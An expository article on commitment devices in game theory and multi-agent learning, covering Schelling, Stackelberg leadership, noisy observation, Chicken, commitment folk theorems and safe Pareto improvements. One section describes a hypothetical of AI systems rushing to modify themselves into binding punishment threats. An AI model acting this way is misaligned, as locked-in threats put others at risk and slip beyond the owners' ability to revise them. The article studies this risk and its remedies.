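# Commitment Devices in Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

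## What commitment devices are and how they bind

A commitment device is anything that makes an agent carry out a stated future action, either by removing its other options or by making them less attractive. The agent can be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Examples include a mortgage contract and a burnt bridge behind an army. Economists have studied such devices since the 1950s because the freedom to change one's mind is sometimes a disadvantage. For example, few people lend to a borrower who can walk away from the debt. Computer scientists took up the subject later, and some now build commitment devices into the simulated worlds where they train artificial agents.

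The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what commitment devices are for. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs, with Row's first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| Row defects | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

Suppose that before play Row promises to cooperate. If Column cooperates, Row gets -1 by keeping the promise and 0 by breaking it. If Column defects, Row gets -3 by keeping it and -2 by breaking it. The promise doesn't change the payoffs, so Row gains 1 by breaking it whatever Column does, and Column can work this out. A promise or threat is credible when its maker would carry it out when the time came, and Row's promise is not. Both players therefore defect and get -2 each, although they could have got -1 each by cooperating. Games like this, in which each player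 gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated, are called social dilemmas.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player already knows everything about the game, so better information would not help them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the game to separate failures of commitment from failures of understanding or communication.

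If Row now loses some amount *p* for defecting, defection pays Row 0 - *p* against a cooperator and -2 - *p* against a defector, so cooperation is better in both cases once *p* exceeds 1. Row's promise is now credible but foolish, because Column can defect against a player who is certain to cooperate, collect 0 and leave Row with -3. Row needs a penalty that applies only to defecting against a cooperator. If Column then moves first, Row will match whatever Column does, so Column gets -1 by cooperating and -2 by defecting, and therefore cooperates. Schelling (1956) worked through a game with this structure in *An Essay on Bargaining* and reached the same condition. One enforceable promise is enough if the other player can move first, but both players must be able to make one if they have to move at the same time.

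### The terms

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. A strategy specifies an action for every situation the player might observe. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

When players move in turn, some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out. In an example from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), with the moves renamed, Column first grabs or yields, and Row sees this and then accepts or punishes. If Column grabs, accepting gives Column 2 and Row 1, while punishing gives both 0. If Column yields and Row accepts, Column gets 1 and Row does better than after a grab. Row threatens to punish a grab. If Column believes the threat,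 Column yields, since 1 is better than 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But if Column did grab, Row would do better to accept. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point of the game onward. This requirement rules out Row's empty threat, so Column grabs. A commitment device can make the threat credible by changing what Row can do, or would want to do, after a grab.

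Experiments with artificial agents mostly use longer games. In a Markov game, the players act over many steps, and their joint actions determine both the rewards and the next state of the world. Each agent follows a policy, a rule (usually a trained neural network) for choosing actions based on what it observes. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, where each learns from its own reward or a shared one. A designer can give the agents a commitment device by changing the environment to restrict their actions or alter their rewards.

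### Schelling's idea and Strotz's

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a one-page memoir from 1993, Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent much of his career on nuclear strategy, recalled coming up with the idea of commitment in graduate school. He had been reading reviews of the first major treatise on game theory, but not the treatise itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea used in practice.

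The 1956 essay argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Schelling's main example is the sale of a house that the buyer values at $20,000, as the seller knows, but would like to buy for $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is the limit does nothing. The buyer can make the limit real through an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At any higher price, the buyer would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the buyer is now better off refusing. By making higher prices worse for themselves, the buyer can get the house for $16,000 from a seller who would rather take that than lose the sale.

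In his 1960 book, Schelling defined commitment mathematically as a visible and irreversible reduction in some of one's own payoffs. Ordinary commitments, threats and promises all fit this definition, but they differ in which payoffs the player reduces and whether the reduction depends on what the other side does. An unconditional commitment works like moving first, which can help or hurt the player depending on the game.

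Game theorists of the 1950s mostly studied what groups of players could achieve if their agreements held, without examining what would make them hold. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits Schelling's book with helping to turn John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten towards games in which agreements are not automatically enforced. Their work in the following decades made refined versions of Nash equilibrium the standard tool for analysing such games.

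A second line of research began at almost the same time and uses the same vocabulary for a different problem. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers one person planning how much to consume over time. A person who discounts the future at a constant rate will stick to the plan, because the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same to them in 1956 as in 1957. With any other pattern of discounting, the person will generally want to abandon the plan later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Someone who foresees this can rule out the later choice or arrange a penalty for it. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs and his own salary, which was spread over twelve months instead of nine at the cost of some interest.

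Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, review the work that grew out of this. They count an arrangement as a commitment device only if it helps people keep to their own plans and has no strategic purpose towards others. An opera subscription may qualify if it is bought to become more cultured, but not if it is bought to keep a husband from a football game. This kind of device works even if nobody else knows about it, as the rope tying Odysseus to the mast would work without the Sirens knowing. A strategic commitment is meant to change how other players behave, so in Schelling's account, making one they cannot see gives up flexibility needlessly.

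### Ways of binding

The most literal way to commit is to remove one's own alternatives. If a driver is going too fast to stop, only the other driver can yield. Stationing a small force where it cannot escape makes full resistance more believable than any declaration could. Schelling also mentions police officers who write the licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the motorist, which leaves nothing to argue about. These commitments work only if the other party learns of them while still able to respond, so a driver who cannot stop gains nothing if the other driver cannot stop either.

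A penalty leaves a player's options open but makes breaking the commitment less attractive. It works only if it exceeds what the player would gain by breaking the commitment. Schelling describes a game in which each player could win with a believable threat, but Row needs a penalty of at least 3 to make one believable and Column needs 4. If the only available penalty lies between the two, Row wins, because the penalty is too small to make Column's threat believable. Someone must also be willing to enforce the penalty. The house buyer's bet is vulnerable because the third party gets nothing if the house sells at $16,000, and would therefore accept a small sum from the seller to cancel the bet. Schelling's 1956 remedy is to bet with so many people that gathering them all to cancel would cost too much.

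A player can commit by delegating a decision to someone with different incentives. In another of Schelling's games, Column moves first and Row second. Column can predict Row's reply to each opening and chooses accordingly, which leaves Row with a payoff of 1. If Row instead hands the second move to an agent whose pay makes one particular reply attractive whatever Column does, Column's best opening changes and Row's payoff rises to 5, or 3 after paying the agent 2. Insurance companies act as such agents in real disputes. A company that must consider its next thousand claims can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can. For delegation to work, the transfer has to be final and the other side has to know what the agent wants. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how future AI systems might bind themselves to one another, Leskelä points out that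 outsiders who cannot verify the principal's intentions may be no better at verifying those of an equally complicated delegate.

Outsiders can more easily understand a delegate that is a simple machine. Leskelä's example is an automatic system for nuclear retaliation, which sensor readings alone could trigger. Such a device is credible to the extent that outsiders can see how it works and persuasion cannot stop it. This rigidity is also dangerous, since weather anomalies have brought nuclear control systems close to mistaken launches. In addition, a mechanism simple enough to verify is usually too simple to express the terms of an interesting contract. Dafoe and colleagues are more hopeful about smart contracts (programs that execute an agreement automatically) and tamper-resistant hardware, which could, without a central authority, carry out commitments that depend on events in the world.

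An agent that is a program can also commit by publishing its code. Other players can read the code before they choose, and their own programs can respond to it. The agent can then promise to cooperate with cooperators without a penalty or judge to enforce the promise. Leskelä traces the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on what is now called program equilibrium. This approach requires that the others can understand the code, that the published code is the code that runs, and that the agent has not secretly arranged something in its surroundings beforehand. Trained neural networks do badly on the first requirement, because an agent can publish all its weights and still leave readers unsure what it will do outside the situations they have tested.

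A contractor with no assets can agree to any fine, since no court will ever collect it. A deposit avoids this problem because someone else already holds the money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a deposit worth more than 1, which a player forfeits by defecting against a cooperator, has the same effect as the penalty *p*. Two people who distrust each other can use deposits if they find a third person they both trust to hold them. The other side also has to know what the deposit is worth to the person who posted it. Schelling saw this problem with hostages, an old form of deposit. A king may send his daughter to an enemy's court and still be unable to convince the enemy that he is fond of her. Splitting a deal into steps can reduce the amount at stake. If two donors each agree to give a million dollars provided the other does, the first to pay risks the full million, but if they alternate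 small payments, neither risks more than one instalment.

Reputation works like a deposit that a party forfeits by breaking its word, except that nobody has to hold it. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with the others, while an employer with a single plant cannot make this argument. The other parties whose opinion counts must learn both what the union said and what it finally accepted, so an opponent may try to keep the talks secret or obscure the outcome until nobody can tell whether the union gave way. Reputation also binds a party only if it has future dealings worth protecting. Leskelä notes that where the stakes grow over time, an agent has reason to behave well while they are small, whatever it intends to do later. A long record of keeping small promises is then weak evidence that the agent will keep a large one.

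### Talk, signals and moves

Cheap talk consists of messages that don't directly affect payoffs and don't bind anyone. It fails to secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can help in other games. Myerson discusses a game in which two players each get 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is friendly, that player gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. A player who expects friendliness does best to be friendly, so if both believe an agreement to be friendly, each has a reason to keep it without a commitment device. Getting both to believe it can be difficult, because even a player who plans to be aggressive gets more if the other is friendly (40 instead of 20).

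Signals are harder to fake than ordinary statements, and they reveal something that is already true. Audited accounts, for example, prove a buyer's income without changing it. The house buyer's bet instead makes the $16,000 limit true, which is Schelling's answer to how the buyer can get the seller to believe in it. Warnings and threats differ in the same way. A householder who tells a trespasser that the police are coming is giving a warning, since any householder would want to call them. A householder who threatens to shoot needs a commitment to be believed, since most people would shrink from shooting. In practice, a single act often both reveals a fact and creates a commitment because, as Schelling observed, moves provide evidence about whoever makes them that speech does not.

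### A classification

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitment devices in three ways. A device is hard if it removes actions and soft if it changes the incentives for taking them. It is unilateral if an agent can bind itself alone, and multilateral if it takes effect when several parties consent, as a legal contract does. Finally, a commitment can be unconditional, fixing an action whatever happens, or conditional on what others do or on events.

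The first of these distinctions blurs when the penalty is large enough. Schelling treated a firm commitment as one with a penalty so large that the player would keep to it in all circumstances, and a soft device with a penalty that large works as well as a hard one. The terms also have different meanings in different literatures. Bryan and colleagues call a device hard if breaking it has large economic consequences and soft if the consequences are mainly psychological. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed instalment is therefore hard in their sense, although it is soft in the 2020 sense.

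The other two distinctions matter more. Unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to find, since any action that is hard to reverse will serve. For example, a large shop makes one when it signs up early for a new development, and smaller tenants can plan around it. Such commitments don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Row's first penalty showed. Conditional commitments can solve the game, but Dafoe and colleagues judge them much harder to construct alone, probably because doing so requires binding oneself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. They suspect this is why most conditional devices in society are multilateral. Several unilateral conditional pledges can also add up to a joint agreement. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same pledge.

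### What a working device needs

For a commitment to work, the other player must see it before acting. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, who can each make a final offer binding by signing it. If their letters cross, both are committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale. A Soviet retaliation system of the kind Leskelä describes would have deterred more if its builders had told more people about it.

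Seeing what a party does is of little use if others cannot tell whether it has carried out its threat or promise. In 1950 the agency that ran American aid to Europe announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not settled the base amounts, which would depend on judgement, so no country could have told afterwards whether it had been rewarded or punished, and the plan was not taken seriously. Workable threats and promises are therefore often tied to something crude but visible, such as carrying a weapon, even when the real concern is its use.

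The commitment must also be hard to undo, and it matters who has the power to undo it. The recipient of a promise can safely have the power to release the promisor, but a threat is useless if its target can cancel it. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out hurts both sides, so both would like a way out. Any loophole that the target can see in advance makes the threat less believable.

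Finally, someone has to enforce the agreement. Schelling says this requires an authority able to punish and a way to tell when punishment is due, and arms control has often lacked both. When conduct is hidden, the parties may have to tie the terms to something they can observe. For example, an employer who cannot see a salesman's effort may pay him based on sales. Enforcement can also be uncertain. If a breach meets the agreed penalty *p* only with probability *q*, a player who cares about the average outcome weighs *q* times *p* against the gain from cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that gain is 1. A penalty of 3 imposed half the time lowers a defector's average payoff by 1.5, which is enough to deter Row. If it is imposed only a quarter of the time, the average loss is 0.75 and Row defects.

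## What one player gains or loses by committing first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment before acting. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed two firms choosing how much to produce. A firm that fixes its output first often earns more than it would if both chose at once, because its rival has to plan around that output. In the game below, Row is the leader.

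| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, Row plays Up, which gives Row 1 more than Down whatever Column does. Column can work this out and plays Left, since Left earns 1 against Up and Right earns nothing. (Up, Left) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it gives Row 2.

If Row commits to Down, Column's best reply is Right, and Row gets 3. Row loses 1 by playing the worse action but gains 2 because Column switches from Left to Right. Merely announcing Down would not be credible, because Row could get 4 by playing Up against Right.

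Row can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which fixes the probability of each action. Let *d* be the probability that Row plays Down. Column earns 1 - *d* on average from Left and *d* from Right, so Column prefers Right whenever *d* is above one half. When Column plays Right, Row earns 4(1 - *d*) + 3*d* = 4 - *d* on average. Row therefore wants to play Down just often enough that Column still plays Right.

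| Row's commitment | Column's reply | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Always Down | Right | 3 | 1 |
| Down 51% of the time | Right | 3.49 | 0.51 |
| Down half the time | Right (tie broken for Row) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Down half the time | Left (tie broken against Row) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If Row plays Down half the time, Column earns the same from either action, but Row's payoff depends on which one Column picks. Theorists usually assume that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, because if Column chose Left at the tie, Row would have no best commitment. Playing Down 50.1% of the time would beat 51%, 50.01% would beat 50.1%, and so on. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a game with the same incentives and finds that in its only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the follower chooses Right at the tie. *Computing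 the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* treats such helpful followers as unlikely in real applications and also studies followers who break ties against the leader. Here, Row can guard against Column choosing Left by playing Down 51% of the time, and loses almost nothing. The assumption matters more in games where the leader cannot make the desired reply strictly better for the follower with a small adjustment.

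A mixed commitment needs a device that shows Column the probabilities but hides the result of the draw until Column has moved, as a randomised patrol schedule does. If Row tossed a coin and showed it to Column before Column moved, Column would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and Row would average only 2.5.

### Why the best commitment does not hurt the leader

Committing to a single action can be a mistake. A player who visibly commits to Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors loses to Paper, while one who commits to playing each option a third of the time does as well as without any commitment. In general, a leader who commits to the best mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is because the leader can always commit to its own strategy from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium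 strategy is then still a best reply, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and another commitment may give it more.

Without assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) compared the leader's payoffs with those in the simultaneous game in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. Ties can allow a range of equilibrium payoffs for the leader, and they showed that this range is at least as high as the same player's range in the simultaneous game. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a neutral device privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

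Conitzer argues that committing gives Row at least as high a payoff as Row's best correlated equilibrium. Finding that equilibrium means choosing the probabilities of the recommendations to maximize Row's payoff, subject to both players wanting to follow them. If Row can commit, only Column has to want to follow its recommendation, and removing a requirement can't lower the maximum. With two players, Row can reach this maximum with an ordinary mixed strategy. With three or more, Row may need to coordinate its own action with the advice it sends to the others.

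These results rule out losses only for the leader. In the game above, Column gets 1 without commitment and about 0.5 when Row commits to its best mixture.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player gains nothing by committing first, even to the best mixed strategy. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which implies that a player loses nothing when the opponent knows the probabilities in its optimal mixed strategy. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) applies the result to two competing taxi firms. If the firms can randomise how they match cars to passengers, the firm that commits first gets exactly what it would get if both chose at the same time.

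### Computing the best commitment

Checking every mixed strategy is impossible. Even a leader with only ten actions who considered nothing but whole percentages would have more than four trillion mixtures to compare. Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 method instead takes each of the follower's actions in turn and finds the most that the leader can get while that action is a best reply. Each of these calculations is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Write *p*(*s*) for the probability of the leader's action *s*, and *L* and *F* for the leader's and follower's payoffs. For a follower action *t*, the program is:

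- maximise the sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *L*(*s*, *t*);
- for every other follower action *t′*, keep the sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × [*F*(*s*, *t*) - *F*(*s*, *t′*)] at zero or above;
- keep every *p*(*s*) at zero or above, with a total of 1.

In the example, let *u* and *d* be the probabilities that Row plays Up and Down. Right is a best reply when *d* is at least *u*, and Row's expected payoff, 4*u* + 3*d*, is then at most 3.5, reached when *u* = *d* = 1/2. Left is a best reply when *u* is at least *d*, and Row's expected payoff, 2*u* + *d*, is then at most 2, reached when *u* = 1. Row therefore commits to playing Up and Down with equal probability.

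The method solves one linear program for each follower action, so it stays fast in large games. Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder, since no known method is fast for every two-player game. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with a total payoff above some threshold is NP-complete, which generally leads computer scientists to stop looking for a fast exact algorithm.

The advantage disappears in games with many moves. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) reports Letchford and Conitzer's earlier result that finding the best commitment becomes NP-hard once a sequential game includes chance events or hidden information. The 2015 paper finds that many of these cases become tractable if the leader can send the follower recommendations. For stochastic games that continue indefinitely, called Markov games here, Letchford and colleagues proved that the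 problem is NP-hard even with recommendations. Algorithms that learn to lead in such games therefore aim for good commitments and are not guaranteed to find the best one. For games in which the leader can also commit to paying the follower, *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) gives efficient algorithms in some cases and proves NP-hardness in others.

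### When the follower sees imperfectly

All of this assumes that Column observes Row's action without error. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argued that even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage. Suppose Row moves first and Column receives a signal of Row's action that is right 99% of the time. Down and Right cannot then be an equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation). If Column is sure that Row will play Down, it will treat a signal of Up as an error and play Right anyway. Row can then switch to Up and get 4, because Column plays Right whatever the signal. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is Up and Left, where Row gets 2, as if it had never moved first. The same argument works for any error rate above zero.

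Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. With a 1% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which Row plays Down 99% of the time. Column always plays Right after a signal of Down, and plays Right about 49% of the time after a signal of Up. When the signal is Up, it is equally likely that Row played Down and the signal was wrong or that Row played Up and the signal was right, so Column is indifferent between its two actions. Column mixes at a rate that makes Row indifferent between Up and Down. Row averages 2.99, almost the 3 it would get from a perfectly visible commitment to Down.

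With an error rate of *e*, Row plays Down with probability 1 - *e*, and Column plays Right after a signal of Up with probability (1 - 4*e*)/(2 - 4*e*). In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) computed every equilibrium of a game with the same incentives and found three at 99% accuracy. These are Bagwell's equilibrium, the one that favours the leader, and one in which Row plays Down only 1% of the time and earns about 2.01 on average. The equilibrium that favours the leader exists as long as accuracy is at least three quarters.

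Noise therefore makes the leader's advantage uncertain but does not eliminate it, and researchers disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one close to full commitment. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reported a laboratory test in which experienced players moved towards the same outcome. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the positive result to many players. It showed that, except in games with specially arranged payoffs, equilibria with small noise approximate at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game.

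A small cost of observing Row's move can undermine commitment, as noise does. If Column is sure that Row will play Down, Column has no reason to pay to check, and if Column doesn't check, Row plays Up. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, such a cost leaves players with the same payoffs as if nobody could observe the leader. It also finds that commitment regains its value if players occasionally make mistakes. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studies contests in which the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

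Commitment can still keep most of its value when the follower observes the leader's action only coarsely, as long as the observation is reliable. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) considers followers who can tell only which group the leader's action belongs to. In thousands of randomly generated games, the leader got most of the value of full commitment once the follower could distinguish two groups instead of one. Random payoffs may not resemble those of any real negotiation, though.

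In some games, the leader does not need to know whether the follower can observe its commitment. Conitzer describes security games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one. If guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them, the defender's best mixed commitment is an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The defender can therefore use the same patrol schedule whether or not the attacker has studied it.

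### When both players can commit

In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) gave every player the power to commit. In the first stage, each player can rule out some of its own strategies. In the second, they play the game that remains. This is enough to help Row in the Up-and-Down game, where Row rules out Up and gets 3.

Ruling out actions in advance does not help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who can still defect will do so, so mutual cooperation requires both players to have ruled out defection. But then either one would have done better to keep the option and exploit the other. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion from Renou's framework in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. The problem remains when players can rule out actions gradually over several stages, as in *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009). Whoever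 gives up defection last would gain by keeping it, and if both give it up at the same stage, either of them would. Cooperation fails here because it needs a conditional commitment, and ruling out an action is unconditional.

Repetition lets a player make a commitment conditional, because a strategy for a repeated game includes reactions to earlier moves. Renou showed that the power to commit can lead to efficient outcomes in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Suppose there are ten rounds. Without commitment, both players defect in the last round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and each player gets a total of -20. Now suppose Row alone commits to cooperating until Column defects and to defecting ever after. Column does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth,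 for a total of -9. Row gets -12, which is worse than Column's total but much better than -20.

### Chicken and the race to commit

The power to rule out actions is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can do harm in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| Row goes straight | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

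If only Row can commit, Row commits to going straight, Column swerves, and Row gets 1. If neither can commit, the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each player goes straight 10% of the time, they crash in 1% of games, and each averages -0.10.

If both players have the device, they decide at the same moment whether to commit to going straight or to wait. A player who waits sees what the other did and swerves if the other has committed. If both wait, they play as before. Committing against a player who waits earns 1, while waiting too would earn only -0.10 on average, so neither can rely on the other to wait. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits about 11% of the time, the chance of a crash doubles to 2%, and the average payoff falls to -0.20. There are also equilibria in which one player always commits and the other always waits, but the game doesn't determine which player does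 which.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. An agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences does not care whether a rival created its bad options on purpose, so it gives way to anyone who has already committed. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, and to do so before learning what the other has done, because it will give way if it learns that its rival has committed. Committing this early leaves little time to think about which commitments are wise. In one example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, so each may be bound to punish behaviour that the other considers fair.

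The Chicken example partly supports this argument. Giving both players the device makes a crash more likely, but the danger of a crash also discourages them from committing. If a crash meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, each would commit only about 1% of the time. An agent has a strong reason not to commit blindly if it takes seriously the chance that its rival has already committed. The race to commit is most dangerous for agents that are too confident of being first or don't consider that others are reasoning the same way.

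### Ways out of the race

The players could make their commitments conditional on each other. In Chicken, each could promise to let a coin toss decide who swerves, provided the other has made the same promise. Each would then average 0 and they would never crash. But the promise must also specify what to do if the other player has not made it. If it requires swerving, a rival gains by committing to go straight. If it requires going straight, two players whose promises differ in some detail will crash. AI systems able to make credible commitments could cooperate on condition that others do, but they could also lock in incompatible demands, according to a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict between powerful AI systems.

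Waiting is a simpler remedy. A player who waits in Chicken loses at most 1 to a committed rival, while a player who commits blindly risks losing 10. But a player known to always wait will lose that 1 every time, so waiting works better as a rule for everyone. Such a rule could impose a delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it. If both players announced that they would go straight, they would discover the clash while they could still withdraw. They might then compete to confirm first, so the rule would also have to govern the order of confirmation. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply to the worry about races, is optimistic that a superintelligent AI could find a solution, but notes that if both sides simply committed before looking, each would be bound to a severe threat.

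Another approach is to accept that threats will sometimes fail and try to make the failures less destructive. This can backfire if it makes players bolder. If each player lost 2 instead of 10 in a Chicken crash, players would take more risks. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each would commit 60% of the time, 40% of games would end in a crash, and the average payoff would fall from -0.20 to -0.80.

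*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player better off with certainty. The proofs do not require predicting who would win the original game, but they do rest on assumptions about how people play, mainly that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Suppose the drivers in Chicken are delegates acting for two owners. The owners arrange to lose only 2 in a collision, but instruct the delegates to treat it as a loss of 10. The delegates therefore play as they did before and still collide in 2% of games, so each owner's average payoff rises from -0.20 to -0.04.

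Surrogate goals apply this idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains that an owner can have an agent respond to threats against something harmless just as it responds to threats against what the owner really values. If threatening the harmless target is no worse for the threatener to carry out, the threatener can switch to it without losing leverage, and carrying out a failed threat then does the owner no harm. Unlike a policy of never giving in to threats, this leaves the threatener no worse off. But the threatener must believe that the agent will respond as promised, and even then has no positive reason to switch. The owner could supply one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original target. If the threatener still ignored the harmless target, the agent would resist real threats more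 than the owner wanted.

Players can also make such an agreement directly, by playing what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. They first commit to the actions they will take in the real game for each combination of announcements, then make the announcements, which mean nothing in themselves. Anyone watching the real game can then check whether they kept their promises. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) builds a token game for a version of Chicken with an extra option to concede. The token game has the same structure as Chicken without that option, but every outcome is better for both players than the corresponding outcome in the original. If they play the token game as they would have played Chicken, both gain, whatever they believed about each other. Because they have to agree on what the announcements mean before making them, they need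 a way to commit jointly before either side has locked in a demand.

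## How conditional and joint commitments change equilibria

A conditional commitment can make cooperation an equilibrium of a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while ruling out actions in advance cannot. Suppose each player simultaneously chooses to cooperate, defect, or hand the decision to a device that cooperates if the other player has chosen the same device and defects otherwise. The underlying payoffs are the same as before, with Row's listed first.

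| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column uses the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | -1, -1 | -3, 0 | -3, 0 |
| Row defects | 0, -3 | -2, -2 | -2, -2 |
| Row uses the device | 0, -3 | -2, -2 | -1, -1 |

If both use the device, each gets -1. If Row switches to defecting, Column's device defects too and Row gets -2. If Row switches to cooperating unconditionally, Column's device still defects and Row gets -3. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium of a game played only once.

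Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If Column defects without using the device, Row's device defects in reply, so Row gets -2 with or without it. Both players must switch to the device to get -1 instead of -2. There are no other equilibria, because the device is Row's only best choice whenever there is some chance that Column has chosen it.

Trying the device is free here, but a small fee would make mutual defection harder to escape. With a fee of 0.1, Row loses 0.1 by using the device against a defector and gains 0.9 by using it against another user. Row should then use it only if the chance that Column will use it is above 10%.

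### Commitments that refer to each other

Some conditional promises do not determine what anyone will do. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their promises. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome fits both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

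Their solution is to have each device respond to the other player's device, not to the action that device produces. Each device specifies one action for every device the opponent might choose, so any two devices determine exactly one outcome. In the shops' case, the device is the advertisement's text, which contains a posted price and a rule for responding to the rival's posted price. If two shops each post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both will charge $450.

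The device in the table works the same way. Kalai and colleagues describe it as a choice of lawyer in a divorce. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else, so each spouse does best to hire a flexible lawyer if the other does. Conditional commitments can also help the players at other people's expense. When shops promise to match each other's prices, for example, undercutting wins no customers, and the shops can keep prices as high as a monopolist would.

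### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single set of conditional devices can have equilibria that produce every feasible and individually rational payoff pair. A pair is feasible if some probability mix of the game's outcomes yields it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. Game theorists call this a folk theorem because it resembles results about repeated games that circulated before anyone published them. The attainable payoffs are the same as in repeated games, even though the players here meet only once.

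In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can limit the other's payoff to -2 by defecting, so any mix of outcomes that gives both players at least -2 is attainable. Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so does a plan in which both players cooperate half the time and Row defects while Column cooperates the other half, which gives Row an average of -0.5 and Column an average of -2.

In the proof, each player's device contains a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remaining fraction to pick an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback actions.

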